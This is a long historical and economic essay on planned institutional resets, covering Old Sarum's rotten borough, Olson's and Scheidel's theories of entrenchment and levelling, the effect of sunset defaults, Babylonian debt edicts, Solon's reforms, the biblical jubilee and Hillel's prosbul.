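# Planned institutional resets: debt jubilees, sunset clauses and periodic constitutional revision

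## What a planned reset is and what it is meant to replace

A planned reset is a rule or decree by which a lawful authority ends existing debts, laws or institutions, or reopens them for decision. The authority may act on the spot or set the terms long in advance. Babylonian kings cancelled debts by decree. The book of Leviticus sets out a return of land every fiftieth year. Some American states ask their voters at fixed intervals whether to call a constitutional convention, and modern legislatures write expiry dates into statutes. These devices come from very different societies and their makers had different aims, but all of them clear or reopen old arrangements without waiting for a catastrophic reset, in which war, revolution, plague or state collapse breaks the established order.

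### Old Sarum and entrenchment

The English parliamentary borough of Old Sarum is an extreme example of the problem that planned resets address. It was a hill in Wiltshire that had once been a cathedral city. The cathedral and the townspeople moved to what is now Salisbury, but the borough kept its right to send two members to the House of Commons. By the eighteenth century it never had more than eleven voters, according to *Rotten Boroughs*, published by ECPPEC, a research project on elections of the period. The right to vote came with owning certain plots, and from 1754 to 1790 a single family, the Pitts of Boconnoc, owned all of them. In 1830, when Manchester and Leeds had no members of their own, *The Times* reported bushes, wheat and barley on the site, but no house. The owner by then was an absentee Irish earl who used the borough to support his family's trading interests in India and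 whose cousins held the seats.

Reformers tried for decades to change this. In 1785 the prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, whose own relations had long controlled Old Sarum, introduced a reform bill, which the Commons rejected by 248 votes to 174. According to History Home, a website on British political history, the bill was defeated by the followers of Charles James Fox, the borough-owners and the holders of government posts, who feared losing influence. In October 1831, after an election had produced a large majority for reform, the House of Lords rejected another bill by 199 votes to 158. Riots followed in Bristol, Derby and Nottingham, and some people died, according to The Peel Web's *Peel's criticism of parliamentary reform*. The Reform Act abolished Old Sarum and 55 other boroughs in 1832.

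Entrenchment is the process by which those who benefit from an arrangement become able to stop others from changing it. Old Sarum was an unusually direct example. The borough's owner chose two members of Parliament, which had to approve any reform, and other borough owners did the same. To keep the system, they only had to prevent a majority from forming against it, because the boroughs would continue to return members until Parliament passed a law to stop them.

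*Mapping the State*, a history of the 1832 reform, describes the defenders' elaborate theory that the jumble of constituencies gave balanced representation to land, commerce, finance and the colonies. Robert Inglis, who sat for Oxford University, told the Commons in 1831 that the system's "absence of symmetry" made it so complete. The theory was partly right, since many towns without a member of their own had county members, or businessmen sitting for other places, who looked after their interests. ECPPEC adds that the small boroughs gave talented young ministers a way into Parliament, but notes that defenders often had a vested interest in the system. An outsider would have struggled to tell sincere defences from self-interested ones. Any method of clearing out old arrangements that starts by judging whether each is still useful will run into the same difficulty.

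### Why long stability may harden an order

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known general account of how such blockages build up, in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). A small group that stands to gain a great deal from a tariff or subsidy has good reason to pay for a lobby, but the millions who each lose a few pence by it do not. Olson called these small groups distributional coalitions. They work to increase their members' share of the national income rather than the income itself. They take time and luck to form but tend to last, so a country collects more of them the longer it stays stable within unchanged borders. This accumulation is the second of the book's nine implications, four of which Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) sets out. The sixth is that such coalitions decide slowly and have crowded agendas and bargaining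 tables.

Econlib illustrates the process with steel. Producers win restrictions on imports, every user of steel pays more, and other industries see the success and form their own lobbies. Each restriction costs the country little, but together they make the economy rigid and slow its growth.

The American wool subsidy fits the account well. After the country imported half the wool for its military uniforms during the Second World War and the Korean War, Congress declared wool a strategic material and passed an Act in 1954 that set up direct payments to producers. The Pentagon took wool off its list of strategic materials in 1960, yet the Act stayed in force, as *End the Wool and Mohair Subsidy*, a set of federal recommendations, points out. The GAO, the federal government's auditor, later told Congress in *Wool and Mohair Program* that the Act's references to national security no longer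 applied. Congress extended the payments several times before phasing them out, and the last marketing year they covered was 1995. Carol Canada (2008) found in *Wool and Mohair Price Support* that producers still received assistance from time to time after that.

Olson argued that if coalitions slow growth, then countries where a dictatorship or foreign occupier has destroyed them "should grow relatively quickly" once a free and stable legal order returns. His examples were West Germany and Japan, which both grew very fast after 1945. But most theories would predict fast growth in a country rebuilding bombed factories with a skilled workforce, so the two cases support Olson's theory only weakly.

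The Stanford historian Walter Scheidel attributes every major fall in material inequality on record to one or more of four causes: mass-mobilization war, transformative revolution, state collapse and lethal pandemic (*Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, 2017, an extract from his book *The Great Leveler*, 2017). The world wars destroyed capital, and governments taxed and inflated away much of what remained. Communist revolutionaries expropriated the rich. State collapse could hurt everyone, but the rich had much more to lose. Plague made labour scarce, so wages rose and rents fell. Lesser violence usually did not reduce inequality. Most wars had no systematic effect on distribution, and most peasant revolts failed.

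Scheidel also looked for peaceful ways to reduce inequality. He found that land reform reduced it most when backed by violence or the threat of violence. Payne's *Book Review* (2019) of *The Great Leveler* reports that he reached the same conclusion about debt relief, the abolition of slavery, democratic institutions and education, each of which was "either violent or ineffective". If this is right, lawful debt cancellation will not undo great concentrations of wealth. On Scheidel's account, catastrophes do not reduce inequality permanently either. New states replaced the fallen ones, populations recovered after plagues, and the levelling effects of the world wars have faded.

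The economist Daniel Waldenström has challenged this thesis for the twentieth century, the period with the best data. *Wealth and History* (Waldenström 2021) compares long-run wealth figures for France, Germany, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Around 1910 the richest one per cent owned between 50 and 70 per cent of private wealth, and by the 1970s they owned 20 to 30 per cent. The trend looks similar in the two countries that stayed out of the world wars, Sweden and Spain, though Sweden is the better test because Spain had a civil war. Waldenström attributes the fall mainly to new wealth at the bottom and in the middle, as ordinary households bought homes and saved for pensions, and less to the ruin of old fortunes at the top. Housing and pension savings grew from about a quarter of private wealth in 1950 to about three quarters. Waldenström allows that the wars may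 have had lasting effects on total wealth in France and Germany, and that the data cannot neatly separate the effects of wars and taxes from those of other factors.

Scheidel responds to the Swedish case by arguing that the wars and the fear of communism changed policy in neutral countries too. That may be true, but it makes his thesis very hard to test on any country after 1914, so earlier cases are better evidence. Iacono's *Book Review* for the London School of Economics cites two, Finland from 1850 to 1900 and Norway from 1892 to 1914, where other researchers have found that inequality fell without a war. Norway is the stronger case, because Finland went through a deadly famine in the 1860s. Iacono still accepts that peaceful levelling has been much rarer than violent levelling.

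Collapse does not always reduce inequality, either. In *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025) measured inequality by the sizes of 47,019 houses, most of them from archaeological sites. They found that inequality fell in England after Roman rule ended around 410, but rose in central Mexico after the city of Teotihuacan declined around 600. They say their sample is too limited to test Scheidel's claim fully.

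Payne objects that many violent shocks did not reduce inequality, so violence alone cannot explain why inequality falls. Payne suggests that the shocks that did reduce it all gave more power to people lower in society, because governments needed soldiers and munitions workers, and landlords needed labourers after a plague. This objection matters most for the design of resets. If the shift in power is what reduces inequality, a lawful device might in principle produce it. A device that cancels debts but leaves the balance of power unchanged would probably have to be used repeatedly.

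Scheidel's measure also covers only part of what planned resets are meant to change. The abolition of Old Sarum would barely affect measured wealth shares, yet it removed an entrenched privilege. Planned resets could fail to reduce wealth inequality and still be good at removing old laws and offices.

### The five parts of a planned reset

Five parts are enough to describe any of these devices and to compare one with another.

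| Part | What it settles | Forms it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What sets the reset off | A ruler's decision, a calendar date, a vote, a measured threshold |
| Scope | What the reset clears or reopens, and what it leaves alone | Certain debts, sales of land, a single statute, a whole constitution |
| Default | What happens if nobody acts | The rule continues, or it ends |
| Decider | Who may renew, replace or exempt | A king, a legislature, a convention, the voters |
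| Enforcer | Who makes the reset hold against those who lose by it | Officials, courts, an organized public |

The easiest part of a planned reset to forget is the enforcer. A reset needs one because a creditor whose claim the law has cancelled still holds the ledger and is often still in a stronger position in the village, and a legislature whose mandate has run out still occupies its building.

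In an ordinary repeal, legislators end a particular law because enough of them have come to oppose it. Nothing obliges them to consider repeal, so the law's beneficiaries can preserve it by keeping the question off the agenda. A planned reset, by contrast, either forces the question onto the agenda or clears a whole class of obligations without examining each one.

The Reform Act of 1832 was a one-off reform. It abolished 56 boroughs but set no date for another review of the boundaries. Someone who worked on the new boundaries described the work as "intended to last for a century", a phrase that *Mapping the State* uses as a chapter title. The new constituencies could then begin to gain defenders of their own. Royal debt decrees are a borderline case, since the king chose the moment each time. They count as planned resets here because they were a recognized act of kingship that covered whole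 classes of debt, and because kings repeated them.

### Why the default matters

Suppose that two legislative chambers and a president must all agree before anything changes, and that each independently favours keeping a certain law with probability 0.6.

If the law continues until someone repeals it, it ends only if all three bodies want it gone. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064, so the law survives with probability 0.936. If the law ends unless someone renews it, all three must want to keep it, and it survives with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The bodies hold the same opinions in both cases, but they disagree with one another 72 per cent of the time, and the law then stays in force under the first rule and lapses under the second. Thomas Jefferson made a version of this argument in 1789, when he denied that a power of repeal was as good as an expiry date.

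This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the three bodies decide independently. One party may control all three, or one lobby may have allies in each. If the three always voted alike, the law would survive with probability 0.6 under either default, and the expiry date would make no difference. If they voted alike half the time and independently the other half, the probability of survival would be 0.768 if the law lasted until repealed and 0.408 if it had to be renewed, which halves the gap. Independence over time is just as doubtful. A law that needed five renewals, with fresh and independent opinions each time, would have about one chance in 2,100 of surviving. Congress extended the wool payments several times because much the same interests were involved in each renewal.

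The 0.6 can also change, because beneficiaries know from the expiry date exactly when to spend their money and call in their favours. If they can raise each body's probability of support from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of renewal rises from 0.216 to 0.729. Any one of the three bodies can also refuse to renew a law it likes until the others make concessions. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the law is good, so expiry by default is as likely to remove a useful safety rule as a pointless subsidy.

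A planned reset can shift the advantage away from those who already hold it, but it works through institutions they may control. Wars, revolutions and plagues broke up entrenched orders without anyone's consent, and they caused terrible suffering. If advanced AI made an order stable enough to prevent such disasters, could planned resets break up entrenched power instead?

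## Debt cancellation by royal decree in Mesopotamia

The earliest known planned resets come from Mesopotamia, the region around the Tigris and Euphrates, mostly in modern Iraq. Its kings were cancelling debts by about 2400 BC. Most of the evidence dates from the Old Babylonian period, about 2000 to 1600 BC, because thousands of clay tablets recording loans, sales and lawsuits survive from that time.

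Babylonians had two words for justice (Charpin 2023, *Civilisation mésopotamienne*). *Kittum*, from a verb meaning "to be stable", was the justice that made debtors repay creditors. *Mīšarum*, from a verb meaning "to go straight", corrected intolerable situations and stopped the rich from crushing the poor. A *mīšarum* edict was a royal decree that cancelled certain debts and tax arrears. A related word, *andurārum*, meant the release of persons or property to their earlier status.

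### How a farming household fell into debt

A farming family's income came mostly from one barley harvest a year. The family used it for food, seed for the next sowing and, if it held land from the king, rent or a share of the crop owed to the palace. Charpin finds that the weeks or even months before the harvest were often precarious. After a flood, a drought or an illness, a family could fall behind on its palace dues or run out of food, and would then borrow barley to last until the next harvest.

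The laws of Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon from 1792 to 1750 BC, allowed lenders to charge 100 sila of interest on every 300 sila of grain (a sila was about a litre), a rate of one third. *Law and Trade in Ancient Mesopotamia and Anatolia* (Veenhof 2020) gives the normal rates as 30 per cent on grain and 20 per cent on silver. At the official price, 300 sila of grain was worth one shekel of silver, which Veenhof describes as a decent monthly wage, so a loan of that size was modest.

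Suppose a farmer borrows 300 sila, a month's wages, at one-third interest and the harvest fails. He owes 400 sila and cannot pay, so the lender writes a new tablet for 400 sila at the same rate. After a second bad year he owes 533 sila, and after a third he owes 300 × (4/3)³, or 711 sila, which is well over two months' wages.

This calculation assumes that the lender charged interest on unpaid interest. If he charged it only on the original 300 sila, the debt after three years would be 600. There is little evidence of which method lenders used. Enmetena, king of Lagash around 2400 BC, cancelled interest-bearing grain loans at home but claimed more than forty years of unpaid rent from the neighbouring city of Umma, which he treated as a barley loan. According to JD Supra's *Sealed According to Law*, he apparently used compound interest and reached a total of half a trillion litres. But he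 was making a case for war, so his calculation is weak evidence of what farmers paid. Observatory's *Debt Forgiveness in the Bronze Age* gives a rate of 20 per cent a year for silver loans to traders, which doubled the principal in five years. That is simple interest, since compound interest would double the debt in under four years. Barley loans usually fell due at the next harvest, so interest compounded only if the parties recorded an unpaid debt as a new loan, and it is unclear how often they did so.

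Lenders could also profit from seasonal price changes, because grain was expensive before the harvest and cheap after it. Suppose a shekel buys 150 sila of barley in spring and 300 after the harvest. A man borrows 150 sila in spring, and the lender records the loan as one shekel of silver at 20 per cent interest. At harvest he owes 1.2 shekels, which he must pay with 360 sila of barley. The laws of Eshnunna, a kingdom north-east of Babylon, prohibited this practice perhaps two generations before Hammurabi.

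Lenders wanted security, often a field. Around 1700 BC, Sherum-ili borrowed a few shekels of silver at 20 per cent and let the lender use his field. He expected to receive whatever the field yielded beyond the debt and interest. In a letter that Veenhof discusses, Sherum-ili's protector wrote on his behalf that the lender had taken the entire harvest.

A borrower could also hand over his wife, his children or himself. By custom the family could later buy back the person or the land, a practice historians call redemption, if it had the silver. Moore (2020), in *Redemption in the Old Babylonian Period*, discusses a tablet from the reign of Hammurabi's son Samsu-iluna in which a father named Ili-bani pays six shekels, about half a year's wages, for the return of his daughter. He was probably a refugee from the southern city of Uruk, so war rather than debt may have separated them. In another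 tablet, a man named Zagagum borrows 17 shekels to redeem his father, though Moore cannot tell whether the father was a captive or a debt slave.

### The edict of Ammi-saduqa

Ammi-saduqa, Hammurabi's great-great-grandson, became king of Babylon in 1646 BC on the conventional chronology. His edict is the most complete to survive from Babylon. Jacob Finkelstein translated it in 1969 for the collection *Ancient Near Eastern Texts*. His translation has 22 numbered sections, and the forum user peacefulpete copied them all out in *jubilee*.

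Nearly half of the sections concern what people owed to the palace. The king cancelled the arrears of farming agents, shepherds, porters and other people who paid dues to the crown, and forbade the collecting officer to sue for payment. For the merchants' associations of Babylon and the country towns, this covered about seventeen years of arrears, from the last cancellation under Ammi-saduqa's father to the first month of Ammi-saduqa's own reign. Agents who collected dead animals from the palace herds no longer had to make up missing hides, sinews and wool. Soldiers and other holders of crown land did not have to give up the palace's share of their crops, but the customary rate still applied to barley grown for sale or profit.

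Section 11 protects merchants who had taken over some of the palace's debt collection. Such a merchant signed a tablet promising to pay the palace what a farmer or herdsman owed it, and received the debtor's own tablet in return. Once the king cancelled the debtor's arrears, the merchant could no longer collect them but still owed the palace. Under Section 11, he could swear that the debtor had paid him nothing, and officials then deducted the amount from his account. The king therefore bore the loss instead of leaving it with merchants who had the means to resist him.

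Section 4 is the central clause on private debt. It covers anyone who had lent barley or silver at interest to "an Akkadian or an Amorite", the two main peoples of the kingdom. The lender's document became void and he could no longer collect. The legal historian Westbrook (2005), in *Law in the Ancient World*, translates the wording as "his tablet is broken". Section 17 applies the same rule to female tavern keepers who had lent beer or barley.

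Section 8 kept commercial debts in force. Anyone who had received silver, barley or goods for a trading journey or a for-profit joint venture still had to repay as agreed. Under section 9, however, if the lender had added a term charging interest once the loan was overdue, the trader could ignore it and repay only the original sum. The distinction between commercial and other loans made sense because farmers usually borrowed to survive, while traders borrowed to make money and shared the risk with their backers. According to Observatory, a trader owed nothing if robbers took the caravan or the ship sank through no fault of his own. Historians disagree about how to classify some loans, such as *qīptum* loans, a form of credit that merchants used for purchases and trading journeys. *qīptum Loans According to a Legal Document from Old Babylonian period* discusses this case.

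Because the edict exempted trade, lenders could evade it by describing a loan to a hungry farmer as something else. The king relied on witnesses to expose such loans, since the lender controlled the written record. Under section 6, if a lender had disguised a loan as a sale or as goods left for safekeeping, the borrower could bring the witnesses to the transaction, and the document was void once they confirmed that the lender took interest. Under section 7, if a lender kept the tablet to himself and claimed that the money was an advance for business, the witnesses testified before a god. If they contradicted him, he had to pay the borrower six times the loan, or die if he could not pay.

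Other lenders might try to collect before the edict took effect. Section 5 orders a refund from anyone who had forced a debtor to pay since the leap month at the end of the old king's last year, just before the new king's first year began. A lender who refused would be put to death. The rule suggests that lenders could expect a cancellation when a king died, and that Ammi-saduqa's officials knew this.

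Under sections 20 and 21, if a citizen of one of seven named cities and regions had given himself, his wife or his children into servitude for a debt, or as a pledge, the king released them. Finkelstein explains in a note that a pledged person's work covered only the interest, so they could work for years without reducing the loan. Slaves born in a citizen's household did not go free, even if their owner had sold or pledged them. This fits the meaning of *andurārum*, because the edict returned people to their earlier status and these people had already been slaves.

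The edict's last section forbids governors and other officials from forcing grain, silver or wool on a soldier's household in return for harvest work. An official who did so would be put to death, and the soldier could keep what he had received. Finkelstein reads this as a permanent rule. Most of the edict applied only to existing debts and arrears, so a lender could make a new loan on the old terms the next day.

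Contracts and lawsuits show that kings ordered the return of land that families had sold, although the surviving texts of the Babylonian edicts do not mention it. *Royally mandated return of property in Larsa*, a chapter of Moore's study, identifies a tablet of Rim-Sin I as the first known edict of this kind. Rim-Sin ruled the southern city of Larsa until Hammurabi conquered it.

### When kings cancelled debts, and why

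A new king usually issued a mīšarum edict soon after he came to the throne. When Abi-eshuh succeeded Samsu-iluna in 1711 BC, he buried his father, observed a period of mourning and then raised a golden torch. Charpin interprets this as imitating the sun god, who was also the god of justice, rising in the east after the darkness. Abi-eshuh then named his second year after the edict. Babylonians dated documents by year names, so even routine ones mentioned the cancellation. For example, the tablet in CDLI's *Text of BE 06/1, 090, Revision 2357092* (2025) records a matter under a barber's responsibility and is dated to the year when Ammi-ditana, Ammi-saduqa's father, remitted the debts "which his country had incurred".

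Kings also issued edicts in the middle of their reigns, when they thought the country needed one. Charpin counts nine in the 116 years between 1711 BC and the fall of Babylon in 1595 BC, or about one every twelve or thirteen years. Only four kings reigned in that time, so at least five of the edicts did not mark an accession. Edicts were about as frequent under the earlier kings Hammurabi and Samsu-iluna. Charpin points out that kings would probably have issued edicts more often if economic trouble had been growing in the later period, which historians have often described as one of decline.

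Over a twelve-year interval between edicts, a loan of 300 sila at one third a year would grow to about 9,500 sila with compound interest, or to 1,500 sila with simple interest. A poor family would have lost its field or given up a child long before that. For anyone who fell into debt soon after an edict, the next one would help mainly by releasing people and returning land, because the lender would already have recovered the loan by taking the security.

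The kings gave religious reasons for their edicts. They said the gods had chosen them to look after their people as a shepherd looks after his flock, and Hammurabi wrote that he was to stop the strong from oppressing the weak. Veenhof takes these reasons seriously but adds that the edicts also served the palace. They made a new king popular, and kings proclaimed them in conquered cities to win over the inhabitants. They also cost the palace less than it seemed, because much of the money it gave up in arrears was uncollectible.

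The king also depended on the people who borrowed, who were his soldiers, labourers, tenants and craftsmen. A soldier received the use of a house, a garden and a field in return for his service, and if he lost his independence to a creditor, the king might lose the soldier. Charpin finds many loans from this period that borrowers had to repay by working at the harvest, which he takes as a sign that labour was chronically short. The palace and private lenders therefore wanted the same workers at harvest time. The edict's ban on officials hiring out soldiers' households by force makes sense if the king was worried about this rivalry, though no section describes it outright.

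These motives help explain how the ruler of an established order could impose a planned reset. Unlike the owners of Old Sarum and similar boroughs, Babylonian lenders had no vote on the reset, and the king had his own reasons to weaken them. The king had much less reason to give up his own claims permanently, and palace dues began to build up again after each edict.

### How far the edicts took effect

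The economist Michael Hudson makes the strongest claims for the edicts. In *... and forgive them their debts* (2018), he argues that Mesopotamian rulers regularly cancelled agrarian debts and enforced the cancellations. In his view, this stopped creditors from taking over the land families lived on, kept farmers loyal and kept the economy balanced for centuries. He regards the rules in Ammi-saduqa's edict against disguised loans as evidence that kings closed loopholes as creditors found them.

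The biblical scholar Lemche (1979), in *Andurārum and Mišarum*, objected that earlier scholars had used circular reasoning to argue that an institution of debt release existed across the region. Some had used the Bible's laws on debt release, including the fiftieth-year jubilee, to interpret the Babylonian evidence, and others had then used that evidence to argue that the biblical laws were old and real. If Lemche is right, the case for enforcement in Babylonia has to rest on Babylonian documents, and the royal texts alone are not enough, because a king's inscription about his own justice is weak evidence of what happened in a village.

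The best evidence therefore comes from private archives and letters. When Abi-eshuh issued his accession edict, a woman imprisoned for her father's debts went free. A lender named Gimillum had made loans in the last years of the previous reign, and Charpin reports that the borrowers did not repay them after the king cancelled them. Other lenders' archives contain groups of loan tablets from the same few years. A borrower who repaid a loan normally got the tablet back and destroyed it, so Veenhof takes these groups to be loans cancelled by a king, whose tablets the lender kept.

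Sherum-ili's protector also relied on an edict. He reminded the lender of the king's decree that "whoever has collected a debt has to pay it back", and told him to return the barley. He could have cited Hammurabi's laws instead, which gave the owner of a pledged field the surplus that Sherum-ili wanted. Veenhof notes that people regularly cited the decrees in letters, but that none of the surviving letters or the hundreds of court records quotes Hammurabi's laws. Babylonians evidently thought that a decree would influence an opponent. But this lender had taken the crop despite the decree, and the letter does not record whether he returned it.

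Some contracts note that the parties made the agreement "after the decree", which meant that the decree could not undo it. At Sippar, a city north of Babylon, the buyer of a property had the scribe record that the sale took place after the local ruler Immerum had ordered the redemption of fields and houses. Buyers would hardly have bothered with such notes if nobody enforced the decrees. The notes also show how buyers and lenders adapted. Veenhof suggests that some waited until after a decree to make an agreement, so a family that needed to sell or borrow when people expected a decree may have found nobody willing to deal.

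Outside Babylonia, some lenders tried to contract out of the decrees. Veenhof describes clauses that required a borrower to repay "even when the king washes away the debts". The Assyriologist Fritz Rudolf Kraus thought that such clauses had no legal force and served only to intimidate borrowers. Veenhof, following Eckart Otto, doubts that lenders would have kept writing them if they could have no effect. No such clause has been found in Babylonia itself, and Veenhof concludes that lenders there had to accept the edicts. This is fairly good evidence that Babylonian kings had more control over lenders than other rulers in the region did.

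Some relief was partial. At Assur, a trading city in the north, the authorities let families who had sold their houses move back in for half the price. Assur's merchants relied on credit, and the measure did not affect their commercial debts.

The documents show that Babylonian kings enforced their edicts, at least in the cases we can follow, but not how many borrowers benefited or whether land and wealth became more equal as a result. The lenders' archives are also a skewed sample, because borrowers destroyed the tablets for loans they repaid. The evidence needed to support Hudson's claim that the edicts kept society in balance may not exist. Charpin warns that the data are still too scattered for a proper economic history of the period.

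Veenhof draws the more limited conclusion that the kings never changed the ordinary law of debt, which let a lender take a defaulter's property or family. They had to keep issuing edicts because the problem "remained basically unsolved". Repetition alone does not show that the edicts failed, since a king who saw cancellation as regular maintenance would also repeat it. But it fits Payne's argument that levelling depends on a shift in power towards poorer people. The edicts removed debts without giving borrowers more power over the next loan, so lenders could put them in debt again at once.

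### Solon's cancellation at Athens

Solon of Athens combined debt cancellation with changes to the law and constitution. In 594 BC, by the traditional date, the Athenians gave him special powers to settle a conflict between rich and poor. Many poor farmers owed part of their crop to wealthier men, and those who defaulted could become slaves, sometimes abroad. Solon cancelled debts in a measure later Greeks called the *seisachtheia*, or shaking-off of burdens. In his poems he says he pulled up the marker stones fixed in the land and brought home Athenians whom creditors had sold overseas. Ancient writers disagreed about how far the measure went, and the fourth-century BC historian Androtion thought Solon had only reduced the interest.

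Solon also banned loans secured on the borrower's person, so a new contract could no longer end in slavery. No surviving Babylonian edict banned such loans. Hammurabi's laws limited debt servitude to three years, but Veenhof finds it difficult to prove that anyone applied the rule.

Solon's political reforms gave ordinary Athenians some means of defending these gains. He opened the highest offices to men who qualified by wealth rather than by birth. He also let any citizen prosecute on behalf of someone who had been wronged, and allowed appeals from officials to a popular court. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, lists the ban on loans secured on the borrower's person, the right to prosecute for others and the right of appeal as the three most democratic features of his reforms. In Babylonia, a debtor who wanted relief depended on the king and his judges.

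The same work includes a story that some of Solon's friends heard of his plan in advance, borrowed heavily, bought land and became rich when he cancelled the debts. Solon's defenders denied that he had any part in it, and the story may be slander, but people with advance knowledge could have profited this way. In Babylon, it was the lenders who stood to gain from early warning, because they could collect debts before the edict.

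Some of the poor had hoped Solon would divide up the land of the rich, but he refused, and his settlement did not bring political peace. Within about 35 years, Peisistratus seized power as tyrant. The ban on enslaving citizens for debt outlasted Peisistratus, although historians disagree about whether Athenians could still be made to work off what they owed.

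## The biblical jubilee and the problem of a known date

Babylonian kings chose when to cancel debts, whereas the Hebrew Bible sets a fixed schedule. Deuteronomy 15 requires creditors to release their neighbours' debts every seventh year. Leviticus 25 describes the jubilee, a fiftieth year in which land goes back to the families that sold it and people who sold themselves go free. The Hebrew word for this release, *deror*, is related to the Akkadian *andurārum*, but Kaplan (2019), in *The Credibility of Liberty*, points out that God commands the biblical release once, at Mount Sinai, and it then recurs every fifty years. Under the law as written, no ruler could withhold it, and anyone could work out when the next one was due.

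### The rules in Deuteronomy and Leviticus

In Deuteronomy, Moses tells creditors to give up their claims on loans to fellow Israelites at the end of every seventh year, known as the sabbatical year. They may still collect from foreigners. Scholars disagree about whether the law cancels the debt or only suspends payment. Cancellation is more likely, according to a note in USCCB's *Deuteronomy*, an edition from the US Catholic bishops. Under the same chapter, Hebrews who have sold themselves into service go free after six years' work. Their master must send them away with animals, grain and wine, a requirement found in no surviving Babylonian edict. These goods would have given them something to live on before they had to borrow again.

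Leviticus 25 makes every seventh year a fallow year, in which nobody may sow or harvest. After seven of these cycles, a blast on a ram's horn on the Day of Atonement opens the jubilee. Israelites who have sold land get it back, and those who have sold themselves into service go home with their children. The chapter does not cancel loans as such, but it forbids Israelites to charge interest to a poor countryman.

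The jubilee has several exceptions. Someone who sells a house in a walled city has one year to buy it back, after which it belongs to the buyer's family for good. Houses in unwalled villages count as farmland and return to the seller. The Levites, who served in the temple, can buy back houses in their own towns at any time. Israelites may keep foreign slaves for life and leave them to their children, but a resident foreigner who has bought an Israelite must free him at the jubilee. The law protects Israelite farming families and exempts most town property, much as Ammi-saduqa's edict exempted trade.

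Neither book names an official to enforce the release. In Deuteronomy, a lender who turns away a poor neighbour answers to God. According to Lieber, Greenberg and colleagues in the encyclopedia article *Sabbatical Year and Jubilee*, the later rabbis held that the jubilee did not begin automatically in the fiftieth year, and that a court had to count the years and proclaim it by sounding the horn.

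### Land priced by the harvest

Leviticus tells buyers and sellers to price land by the number of harvests left before the next jubilee, because the seller "is selling you a given number of harvests". If a field yields crops worth 10 shekels a year after costs, and we ignore the fallow years, it is worth 300 shekels thirty years before the jubilee and 50 shekels five years before. The seller or a relative can buy the field back early. Ten years into the thirty, he would pay 200 shekels for the twenty remaining harvests. An Israelite who has sold himself to a resident foreigner can buy his freedom in the same way, at a price based on a hired worker's wages for the years left until the jubilee.

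A buyer who can earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere would pay less than 300 shekels for thirty harvests, because a crop thirty years away is worth less to him than one this summer. The value of *n* harvests today is 10 × (1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ)/0.1, or about 94 shekels for thirty harvests and 38 for five. The field would be worth 100 if he could keep it for ever. A family that sells thirty years before the jubilee therefore gets only about 6 shekels less than it would from a permanent sale, and its land eventually returns. A family that falls into trouble five years before the jubilee can raise only about 38 shekels on the same field, so the rule protects its heirs but leaves it with less cash when it needs it.

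On either calculation, the buyer loses nothing unexpected when the jubilee comes, because he has in effect taken out a lease and paid only for the years he received. Greenberg reports a similar suggestion by the scholar Yochanan Muffs that, in the theory of Leviticus, buyers never paid the full price of land, so no sale could be final. Such a buyer has little reason to resist the jubilee, but he may neglect the soil in the last few years, as any tenant might near the end of a lease.

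An outright ban on selling land was easier to evade than a time limit on sales. At Nuzi, a town in northern Mesopotamia in the mid-second millennium BC, custom forbade families to sell their ancestral land to outsiders. Greenberg describes how sellers there "adopted" the buyer as a son and accepted the price as his gift. Leviticus allowed the sale but limited how long it lasted, which gave people less reason to invent such a fiction. Anyone who wanted to own property permanently could also buy a house in a walled city.

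### Why loans behave differently

Under Leviticus, a buyer of land can pay less the closer the jubilee is, because he must return the land then. A lender has already handed over his money when the debt is cancelled, so he loses whatever has not been repaid. How he protects himself depends on whether he knows the cancellation date in advance.

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans and needs a return of *r* to make them worthwhile. Cancellations strike at random, with probability *h* each year, and when one comes he loses the whole loan. If he charges interest at rate *i*, he receives 1 + *i* with probability 1 − *h* and otherwise nothing. He earns the return he needs, on average, when

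(1 − *h*)(1 + *i*) = 1 + *r*, so *i* = (1 + *r*)/(1 − *h*) − 1.

With *r* at 10 per cent and *h* at one in seven, *i* is about 28 per cent. Credit is expensive but available every year, and borrowers in effect pay in advance for the chance of a release.

Now suppose cancellations come just as often but on a known date, every seventh year. The lender can charge 10 per cent on any loan due before the date. For a loan due after it, *h* is 1 and no interest rate is high enough, because the lender will collect nothing. He will either refuse to lend or insist on repayment before the date.

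The ban on interest made this problem worse. An Israelite lender could not lawfully charge a poor countryman any interest, let alone 28 per cent, so he could respond to the risk only by lending less. The fallow probably added to the difficulty, because a family that observed it had no crop in the seventh year, when it was most likely to need a loan, and could not repay from a new harvest until after the release. David Hoffmann, whose view Lieber reports, thought the fallow explained the release, since debtors with no harvest could not pay, while foreigners, whose income did not depend on the fallow, still could.

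Deuteronomy 15:9 shows that its author expected lenders to hold back as the year of remission approached. Moses warns Israelites against the "mean thought" that the year is near, and against giving a needy neighbour nothing because of it. The warning is also some evidence that the law cancelled debts rather than postponing them, since a delay in payment would have been a much weaker reason to refuse a loan. But the warning relies on lenders' consciences to make them accept a loss they know is coming.

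Michael Hudson, who argues that debt cancellations kept Babylonian society in balance, objects to modern calculations of this kind. In *Modern (Mis)interpretations of Clean Slates*, he notes that no ancient writer is known to have connected interest rates with risk. That is a good reason not to treat the 28 per cent as a description of ancient lending. But a known date causes a problem even if the lender notices only that he will not get his money back, as Deuteronomy describes.

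### The prosbul

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law compiled by rabbis around AD 200, credits the prosbul to Hillel, a sage of the late first century BC. This declaration let a lender collect a debt after the sabbatical year. In the translation in Sefaria's *History of the Prosbul*, Hillel introduced it because he saw people refusing to lend to one another, which broke the command in Deuteronomy 15:9. The lender named the judges of a certain place and declared of any debt owed to him, "I shall collect it whenever I desire". The judges or witnesses then signed.

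The device relied on an existing gap in the release. Deuteronomy tells a creditor to release what his "brother" owes him, and the rabbis reasoned that a court was not a brother. A debt therefore survived if the lender had handed the loan documents to a court before the release. Rothkoff explains in *Prosbul* that Hillel extended this slightly, so that the lender could make the declaration and keep the documents. The judges hardly had to be involved. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sheviit.10.2*, part of a later commentary on the Mishnah by rabbis in Palestine, one rabbi allowed a lender to name judges who were in Rome.

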